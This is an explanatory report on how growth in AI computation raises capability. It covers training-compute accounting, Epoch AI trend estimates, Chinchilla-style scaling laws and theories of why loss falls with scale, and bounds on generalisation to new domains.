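# How faster AI computation affects capability growth: data processing, simulation and generalisation across domains

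## What faster computation is and how it could raise capability

Modern artificial intelligence runs on neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network, making many small corrections that bring its output closer to a set of examples or increase its reward at some task. Training and using the network both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the amount of calculation in a training run has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. Over the same period, AI went from recognising objects in small pictures to writing software. Researchers disagree about how much of this progress comes from the extra arithmetic,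 how far the gains carry over to tasks outside the training, and whether they arrive gradually or suddenly.

### Counting operations

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The compute of a task is the number of FLOP it takes. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the two quantities are often confused.

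Training compute is the computation used to make a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers or acts, including any reasoning it writes before answering. Developers also use a large amount of compute for research, including small-scale trial runs, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax (the last two are Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they went public). These are shares of money. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share measured in FLOP is probably somewhat smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing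 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided about evenly between research and development and serving users. If the 9.6% figure, which is for 2024, still held in 2025, the final runs behind released models used about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute that year.

For language models a short rule gives training compute closely enough for most purposes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains that the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes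 about twice as many, adding 4 more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same count.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations component by component for Meta's Llama 2 models and got 12% more than 6ND for the smallest and 20% more for the largest. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so N has to be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts 13 billion active parameters for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion in total.

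Training by trial and reward takes more computation per token, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one extra forward pass to generate the text and another for a comparison with a reference model. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

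### A worked example

Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, serves well as an example because its makers published the inputs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens before the later stages. So

C ≈ 6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Now suppose a cluster of 5,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. (The cluster is invented; Reflection used newer chips.) No cluster runs at its peak, since chips wait for data, for memory and for each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful calculation. The makers of another language model, *EngGPT2* (2026), observed an average of 21% over a pre-training run of about 23 days on up to 512 chips, and Denain and Wu assume 15%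 to 35%. At 25%, the run takes

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (5,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 million seconds, or about 31 days.

A cluster ten times as fast finishes the same run in 3.1 days. The developer could instead use the full month for one larger run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or for ten runs of the original size, one after another, learning something from each.

### Throughput, serial speed and price

"Ten times faster" can describe quite different purchases. The table varies the example, with a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

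| Change to the run | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (5,000 chips, 25% utilisation) | 31 | $7.5 million |
| Ten times as many chips, same utilisation | 3.1 | $7.5 million |
| Ten times as many chips, utilisation falls to 15% | 5.2 | $12.5 million |
| Each chip ten times as fast, same hourly price | 3.1 | $0.75 million |
| Same chips at a tenth of the price | 31 | $0.75 million |

Throughput is the total number of operations per second across all the chips. A developer can always buy more of it, though some of the gain is lost if the larger cluster is harder to keep busy. Cheaper operations leave money for more runs but don't shorten the time each run takes.

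Neither of these guarantees serial speed, which is how quickly one chain of dependent steps can finish. Training is such a chain because each correction starts from the parameters left by the previous one. Extra chips let each step process more data, which reduces the number of steps only up to a point.

The difference is clearest at inference. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. Inference costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning from a model of Beam's size take about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is less than half a second of work for a single H100 at its peak. But the user waits nearly five minutes at 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes as the slowest speed that users will accept.

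Most of that delay comes from memory, because the hardware has to move the model's parameters from memory to the processors for every new token. Epoch AI calculated that for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips has to move 500 gigabytes per step, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds even with perfect hardware. Operators serve many users in a batch, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. With requests of moderate length, total output per rack rises until there are roughly 870 simultaneous users, after which it stays flat and each user gets slower service. An operator can therefore trade serial speed against throughput on the same machines.

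Software can also speed up computation. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which roughly triples the output of the writing stage at a fixed batch size. Speed beyond a person's reading pace used to matter little. Epoch AI considers reading pace an obsolete standard now that models work in agentic loops, where a model acts, processes the result and acts again with no reader in between.

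### Routes from computation to capability

The oldest way to raise capability with faster computation is to process more data. In pre-training, a language model goes through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures its error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 1.39 if p is a quarter and 0.69 if p is a half. The average cannot reach zero because text is never fully predictable, and the part above the lowest achievable value is called the reducible loss. More throughput lets a bigger model train on more text in the same number of months, and the loss falls in a regular way that scaling laws describe. Whether a lower loss makes the model better at a particular job has to be tested separately.

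In simulation, the computer also produces the data it learns from. In reinforcement learning, the system has no demonstrations to imitate, so it tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Physical trials are slow and can break equipment, whereas a simulator can run thousands at once, as quickly as the chips allow. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Most of its training compute went into playing simulated games, according to Epoch AI. Language models now practise similarly on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Reflection trained Beam on more than 100 million attempts, using about 10,500 chips over four weeks.

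A model can also reason for longer before it answers, which uses more inference compute on each problem but leaves the parameters unchanged. This is practical only if the price per token is low enough to justify the extra reasoning and serial speed is high enough that people can wait for the answer.

Faster computation can also raise capability indirectly, because researchers with more compute can test more ideas, and the good ones improve every later model. Higher throughput lets them run more tests at once. Shorter runs also help, because the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be. A team whose tests take three days can complete ten rounds in a month, using the results of each to plan the next. If each test takes a month, the team completes only one round, however many tests it runs at once.

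All of these routes can raise a score without making a system more broadly capable, so the terms for breadth need defining. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. An easy test is a new photograph of a familiar kind of kitchen. Cases that differ in kind from the training data are out-of-distribution, such as a workshop for a robot trained only in kitchens. Transfer is an improvement in one domain that results from training in another, as when training on programming makes a model better at mathematics.

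More compute usually comes with more data, which makes transfer hard to establish. A larger model may do better at law because skills from other domains carried over, or because its training data included more legal text. To tell these apart, an experimenter must control the training data, and outsiders do not even know what data most commercial models were trained on.

### How fast computation is growing

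Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. At this pace, the tenfold speed-up in the example above equals about 17 months of growth.

Chips have improved far more slowly than that. On the dashboard, performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. It was almost flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The cost of training has been rising 3.5× a year. The product of the two rates is 5.2× a year, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, around three quarters of that growth comes from developers spending more.

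A breakdown by physical cause supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to large training runs since 2018 and found that chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips per run 1.69× and the length of runs 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for only about a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6×, below the 4.2× Epoch AI measures directly, because the records for many models are incomplete. Run length is the component that most obviously cannot keep growing. The limits on run length and on other kinds of expansion matter most for the growth models.

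Figures for the world's supply of chips can measure either the existing stock or what the industry adds each year. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by peak 8-bit operations per second, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many as an H100 counts as 2.3. The dashboard's figure of 2.5× a year since 2024 is the growth in additions, measured by the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown faster, by approximately 3.3× a year since 2022.

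These numbers are compatible. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled during that year, so about 13 million were added. If additions grow 2.5× in 2026, to 33 million, the stock will grow 2.7×, to 53 million. If additions grow 2.5× again the following year, the stock will grow 2.6×. Its growth rate gradually falls towards that of the additions. Even if annual sales stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still grow by two thirds in the first year. A slowdown in the growth of chip sales therefore takes time to affect how much computing researchers have.

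A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's total if the company takes a larger share of that total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025.

Counts of peak operations understate improvements in inference capacity because memory often limits inference speed. An 18 November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the inference that AI agents need, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The higher figure comes from a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

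Better training methods add to the gains from physical compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since some reference date. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 6×. Combined with 5× annual growth in physical compute, this makes effective compute grow about 15× a year, with a range of 10× to 30× from the uncertainty about algorithms alone. Multiplying the gains assumes that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, which may not be true.

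Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Operations per dollar rose by half in a year, so cheaper chips can account for only a small part of this fall. Most of the rest has to come from models and software that need fewer operations for the same result.

### Three senses of "rapid"

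People who agree on every figure above can still disagree about whether AI progress is rapid, because the word has at least three meanings.

Fast growth can mean a high steady rate. The compute used to train frontier models, for example, has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the dashboard, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

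Progress accelerates when its rate increases. The same dashboard shows 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so progress accelerated if the frontier as a whole moved from that rate to the higher one. Acceleration can happen at a single moment or build up over years. Epoch AI acknowledges that its detection method looks for one breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

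A sudden jump is a quick change in level that is large compared with the earlier trend. If scores had been rising by 14 points a year, a model that scored 28 points above the previous month's best would be a jump of two years' progress. The old rate might well resume afterwards.

Growth can be rapid even as it slows. Quarterly additions of chip capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is a sharp slowdown but still a high rate. Whether growth appears to speed up also depends on the scale. A quantity that multiplies by five every year forms an ever steeper curve on a linear axis and a straight line on a logarithmic one, so a claim that progress is speeding up means little without a stated scale.

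## Theory: why error falls as computation grows

The loss of a language model falls so regularly with size and training data that a formula with five constants describes it well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the lowest achievable loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. Their sum is the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the parameter term by about a fifth.

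### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

A budget of C ≈ 6ND operations fixes the product of N and D, so a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N). The reducible loss then depends on N alone:

A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The parameter term falls as N grows and the data term rises. Their sum is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

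α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Putting this N back into A/N^α, and this D back into B/D^β, gives the same power of C both times. So under the best split

reducible loss ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants for this formula were off, because their fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from a published figure and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. These give γ = 0.178. Tenfold compute then leaves 10^(−0.178) = 0.66 of the reducible loss, so it removes about a third. (The original constants give 30%.)

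The table uses the corrected constants. Its first row is for the amount of computation used to train Chinchilla, the model with which Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, close to the values in that row.

| Compute | Best N | Best D | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
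| 10 times as much | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 770 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

If the developer keeps the model at 72 billion parameters and uses the first tenfold increase in computation entirely for more text, the reducible loss falls by 28% instead of 34%. The next tenfold increase removes only 17%, because the parameter term hasn't changed.

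In each row of the table, the reducible loss is lower than in the row above by the same proportion, and the compute costs ten times as much at a fixed price per operation. Each halving of the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. With training compute growing 5× a year, the reducible loss falls by a quarter each year. This rate is constant, but it depends on compute growing exponentially. If spending stopped growing and compute rose only with chip performance per dollar, at 1.49× a year, the reducible loss would fall by about 7% a year.

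The gains look small in absolute terms. A thousandfold increase in compute raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean, e^(−L)) from 13.9% in the first row to 15.5% in the last. Whether this matters depends on which predictions improved, which can't be determined from the average.

### The dimension of the data

The derivation above assumes the power laws. One explanation for them is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start by approximating a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. The model divides this d-dimensional cube into small cubes of side s and fits a linear function in each. It needs about s^(−d) small cubes, and each uses some parameters, so N is proportional to s^(−d). The error inside a small cube is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional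 to s⁴. Since s shrinks as N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

Halving s therefore divides the loss by 16, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters. That is 16 times as many if d is 4, and about a million times as many if d is 20.

Sharma and Kaplan take d to be the number of independent ways in which the data vary that matter for the task. For portraits these might include the angle, the light and the expression, so d is much smaller than the millions of numbers in a photograph. The data then lie on a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data. With D examples spread over the manifold, the distance from a new case to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d), so extra examples reduce this distance slowly when d is large. They also describe a regime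 where the model's size is the bottleneck. More data then only averages out the random differences between training samples, and the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction that α is about 4/d. It held almost exactly for artificial data whose dimension they controlled, but much less well for language. The exponent then accepted for language models, 0.076, implied a d of about 53, whereas measurements inside a GPT-type model gave at least 90. The theory allows this gap because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher when the function being learned has a simple structure. However, a limit this far below the actual exponent does little to explain it.

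The gap has since grown. The figure of 0.076 came from a fit that left out the floor E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving it out can understate an exponent by a factor of two. With the corrected α of 0.35, the implied dimension drops to about 11. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that text is a sequence of discrete tokens, with no obvious manifold.

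### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains falling error without using geometry. It assumes that predicting text takes very many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first. The probability that a prediction requires the k-th most common quantum follows a power law, proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

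A model that has learned only the first n skills still fails wherever it needs another, so its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining skills, which is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the loss falls as N^(−α), which is the parameter term of the loss formula. If a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, D examples are enough for a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

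The returns diminish because the remaining skills are rare. With α = 0.35, going from 1,000 skills to 10,000 removes 55% of the reducible loss, and removing 55% of what remains takes another 90,000 skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task made up of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the networks had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyses the same effect mathematically and notes that the total loss falls smoothly only if there are many tasks. Loss can therefore fall smoothly even when individual abilities improve suddenly.

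The evidence from real language models is mixed. In the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss dropped at one size. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, which would mean that a typical prediction depends on many skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in a stable order across model families, which supports the assumption of a common sequence.

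The exponents fit less well. A parameter exponent α of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The original, faulty constants came much closer, with an implied data exponent of 0.25 and a fitted one of 0.28.

The two explanations may describe different limits of one process. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model that reduces to learning discrete skills under some conditions and to approximating a smooth distribution under others. In this model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of an unlearned tail of rare patterns and derive separate laws for parameters, data and compute. In their account, the tightest bottleneck determines the loss.

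### Whether better data can steepen the curve

Until recently, nobody could predict a language model's exponent from its training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did so for the data exponent in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They argue that the amount of training text limits how far back a model can usefully look. Words that are far apart are only weakly correlated, and in a small body of text this correlation is lost in random noise. More text reduces the noise, so the model can use more distant words.

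Cagnetta and colleagues found that in TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the correlation between tokens falls as a power of the distance between them, with an exponent of 0.88. The uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the length of the preceding context, with an exponent of 0.325. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the amount of text, so more text makes weaker, longer-range correlations detectable. The usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2 × 0.88)), or by nearly half for each doubling of the data, and the loss should fall as a power of D with an exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185. The same calculation gives 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions matched the results of models the researchers trained, without any adjustable constants. However, the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of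 tokens, and today's models handle more than 100,000.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the network design behind most language models, to predict random walks on a randomly wired graph of about 8,000 points. The loss fell as a power law even though nothing in these data follows one, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on power laws in the data. The data did affect how steeply the loss fell. When the researchers replaced text generated from word-pair statistics with text generated by small language models, the exponent for parameter count dropped from about 1 to 0.5, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5.

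The power law might come from the network rather than the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model represents far more concepts than its width, the number of values it uses internally for each token. The representations therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. In a toy model with little overlap, the network did not represent the rarer features, and the loss depended on their frequencies, much as Michaud and colleagues assume. With strong overlap, the network represented all the features imperfectly, and the loss fell as 1/width for a wide range of frequencies. Four families of open language models had strong overlap, so real models are more likely to represent a rare concept imperfectly than to omit it.

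Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that all current language models have an exponent of one third for both data and parameters. This would make γ one sixth, so using ten times as much compute would remove 32% of the reducible loss. Data from three model families agree with these values, but fits that let the exponents vary also work well, so the agreement doesn't prove that the exponents are fixed.

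If Liu and Gore are right, better data and better designs multiply the reducible loss by a constant without changing the exponent. Cutting the reducible loss by 10% would then be equivalent to using 1.9 times the compute at every scale, which would justify multiplying compute-equivalent gains together, as in estimates of effective compute. If the exponent depends on the text, as Cagnetta and colleagues found, better data could steepen the curve, and the benefit would grow with scale. The experiments don't settle this. Cagnetta and colleagues studied training limited only by data, whereas Liu and Gore's law describes a single pass through a very large dataset, so each could be right for its own conditions.

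Liu and Gore also argue that the data term reflects the number of training steps more than the amount of fresh text. If so, repeating text could keep lowering the loss, and serial speed would matter more than the loss formula implies.

### Unfamiliar domains

All these results concern the average loss on text drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and accuracy on that text does not in general guarantee accuracy on text from other distributions. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted generalisation to new domains infeasible, and they limit how far a new domain may depart from a reference distribution that averages over the possible domains.

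Their measure of distance leads to a simple bound. For every possible case, let r be the number of times more often it occurs in the new domain than in the reference. Let M be the average of r² over the reference, which is 1 if the two are identical and larger the more they differ. Suppose the error on each case lies between 0 and 1, and averages ε on the reference. The error in the new domain is the reference average of r × error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of M times the average squared error. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so

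error in the new domain ≤ √(M × ε)

If the error on the reference is 1%, the error on the new domain is at most 20% when M is 4, 50% when M is 25 and 100% when M is 100. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be far lower. If the new domain contains cases that never occur in the reference, M is infinite and the bound does not limit the error.

More compute can lower ε but does not by itself change the difference between two domains. Suppose ε fell as C^(−0.178), like the reducible loss. The ceiling would then fall as C^(−0.089), so tenfold compute would lower ε by a third but the ceiling by only 19%.

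M also depends on the features the network extracts. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between domains in the network's internal representation. A kitchen and a workshop may be close together there if the network represents both as graspable handles, flat surfaces and obstacles. Features that the domains share reduce M, but they must also be informative, since a network that represented every scene identically would have M = 1 and a high error everywhere. Larger models might learn more of these shared features, but nothing in the bound implies it.

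The bound also assumes that the same features require the same response in both domains. A robot that has learned in kitchens to pull every handle will do badly in a workshop where some handles need pushing, even if its error in kitchens is very small.

In the discrete-skills model, the same improvement can affect domains very differently. The step from 1,000 skills to 10,000 removes 55% of the reducible loss on the training distribution. A domain that relies entirely on the newly learned skills goes from complete failure to success, while domains that need only the 1,000 skills already learned, or only rarer skills not yet learned, don't improve. A developer could also cause a rare skill to be learned earlier by adding training text that uses it, which would improve the domain without any transfer.

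### Constants, practical tasks and the end of the curve

Most of these theories concern the shape of the curve, and a few predict its slope. Researchers still have to estimate the constants A, B and E from experiments, and the estimates are imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error for B is more than half the estimate. Their constants give Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.16, while the original constants give 0.23.

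Barkeshli and colleagues see no theoretical basis for adding the formula's two terms, and they found that a small neural network predicted held-out results from the same runs with roughly half the squared error that the formula did. Their preferred method still gave a γ of 0.16, so the rough size of the benefit from tenfold compute does not depend on the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes.

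Theory gives no exponent for practical tasks. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models predicted a large share of tokens almost perfectly, and that these contributed very little to the average loss. Most of the loss came from tokens to which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. These may not be the tokens that decide whether a program runs or a proof is valid. A developer also cannot assume that the exponent for one kind of data holds for another, because Bahri and colleagues found that changing the inputs, by switching datasets or adding noise, strongly affected the exponents.

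The power law must end somewhere. Sharma and Kaplan point out that a growing model eventually overfits a finite dataset, and that the data's unpredictability limits how far error can fall even without overfitting. In their theory, the range over which the law holds grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which would explain why it has lasted so long for language. The theory doesn't give a date or a budget at which progress stops.

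Measurements do not show where error stops falling either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for all the versions of the loss formula that matched them at least as well as the standard fit, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better software for fitting the curves would remove some of this variation, but on artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of 75.

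## Experiments on language pre-training: processing more data

The loss formula came out of a disagreement about how to spend extra compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) ran the first large set of experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their transformers had 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers). The training sets contained 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as nothing else limited it. At a fixed number of parameters, making the network deeper or wider usually changed the loss by only a few percent.

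Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most new compute into model size. In their fits, the best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the best dataset size D grew as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

They also measured how far extra chips can shorten a run. Let S be the number of training steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, and let S_min and E_min be the lowest values that any batch size allows. Then

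(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

A developer who accepts twice the minimum number of training steps needs twice the minimum data. Getting within 10% of the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum data and 11 times the minimum compute. The batch size that balances steps against data roughly doubled for every 13% fall in loss, so better models could use more chips at once. Under Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would train for only about 7% more steps.

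Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead, in 2022, that parameters and data should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for tenfold compute. They based this on three estimates of how the best model size N grows with compute C: C^0.50 from the lowest points of whole training curves, C^0.49 from groups of runs with equal compute, and C^0.46 from the loss formula. They tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model.

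| Use of about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule, extrapolated | 800 billion | 120 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also uses about a quarter as much compute per token when it runs.

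The new rule also made serial speed more important. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the efficient batch size grows only as C^0.24, where C is compute. If data grows as C^0.5, training with ten times the compute takes about 80% more steps, which must run one after another.

### Why the recommendations differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run. The schedule turned out to be a minor factor. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result on two datasets and then changed one thing at a time. They did more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million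 parameters. The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a after each change.

| Setting | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer's operations | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up matched to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

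The output layer, which turns the network's internal values into probabilities for the next token, accounts for about 10% of the operations in the larger models but up to 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out of the count made small models appear to need far less computation than they did. Kaplan and colleagues also raised the learning rate from near zero over the first 1.57 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient just to complete this warm-up. The fixed batch size also gave small models too few training steps.

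All three errors were largest in the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the trend. Several developers used this trend to choose the size of much larger models, including GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation has held up better than their constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper can be read as giving three different sizes for each model, which differ by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter under all three. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio but not its trend. Adding a constant to every size, which resembles leaving some layers out of the count, did change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that later groups, including DeepSeek, also found that model size and training data should grow equally,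 and that the loss formula implies this only if its two exponents are equal.

The most widely used fitting method is itself biased, because it fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute, and the true curve is lopsided. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to data that Meta had published for Llama 3, and it overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%. The error wasted only 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $1.4 million, because the loss changes little near the best split between parameters and tokens. Extrapolation is riskier when the small runs all have similar ratios of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found this problem in 13 of 24 published designs.

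Developers now often depart from the best split on purpose, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. For an ordinary model of 23.4 billion parameters, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that a developer could reach the same loss with about a quarter of the training compute, but would need a model nearly four times as expensive to use. (Beam's inactive parameters also help, so the penalty in its case is probably smaller.)

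### When computation outruns text

If training compute grows 5× a year, the amount of text required under the loss formula grows about 2.2× a year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3% a year. Developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text within a few years, according to projections cited in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

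The simplest response is to train on the same text for several passes, called epochs. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four epochs did almost no harm compared with fresh text. They also found that worthwhile gains continued to about 16 epochs and ended at 40. In other experiments, repetition did more damage, especially in larger models.

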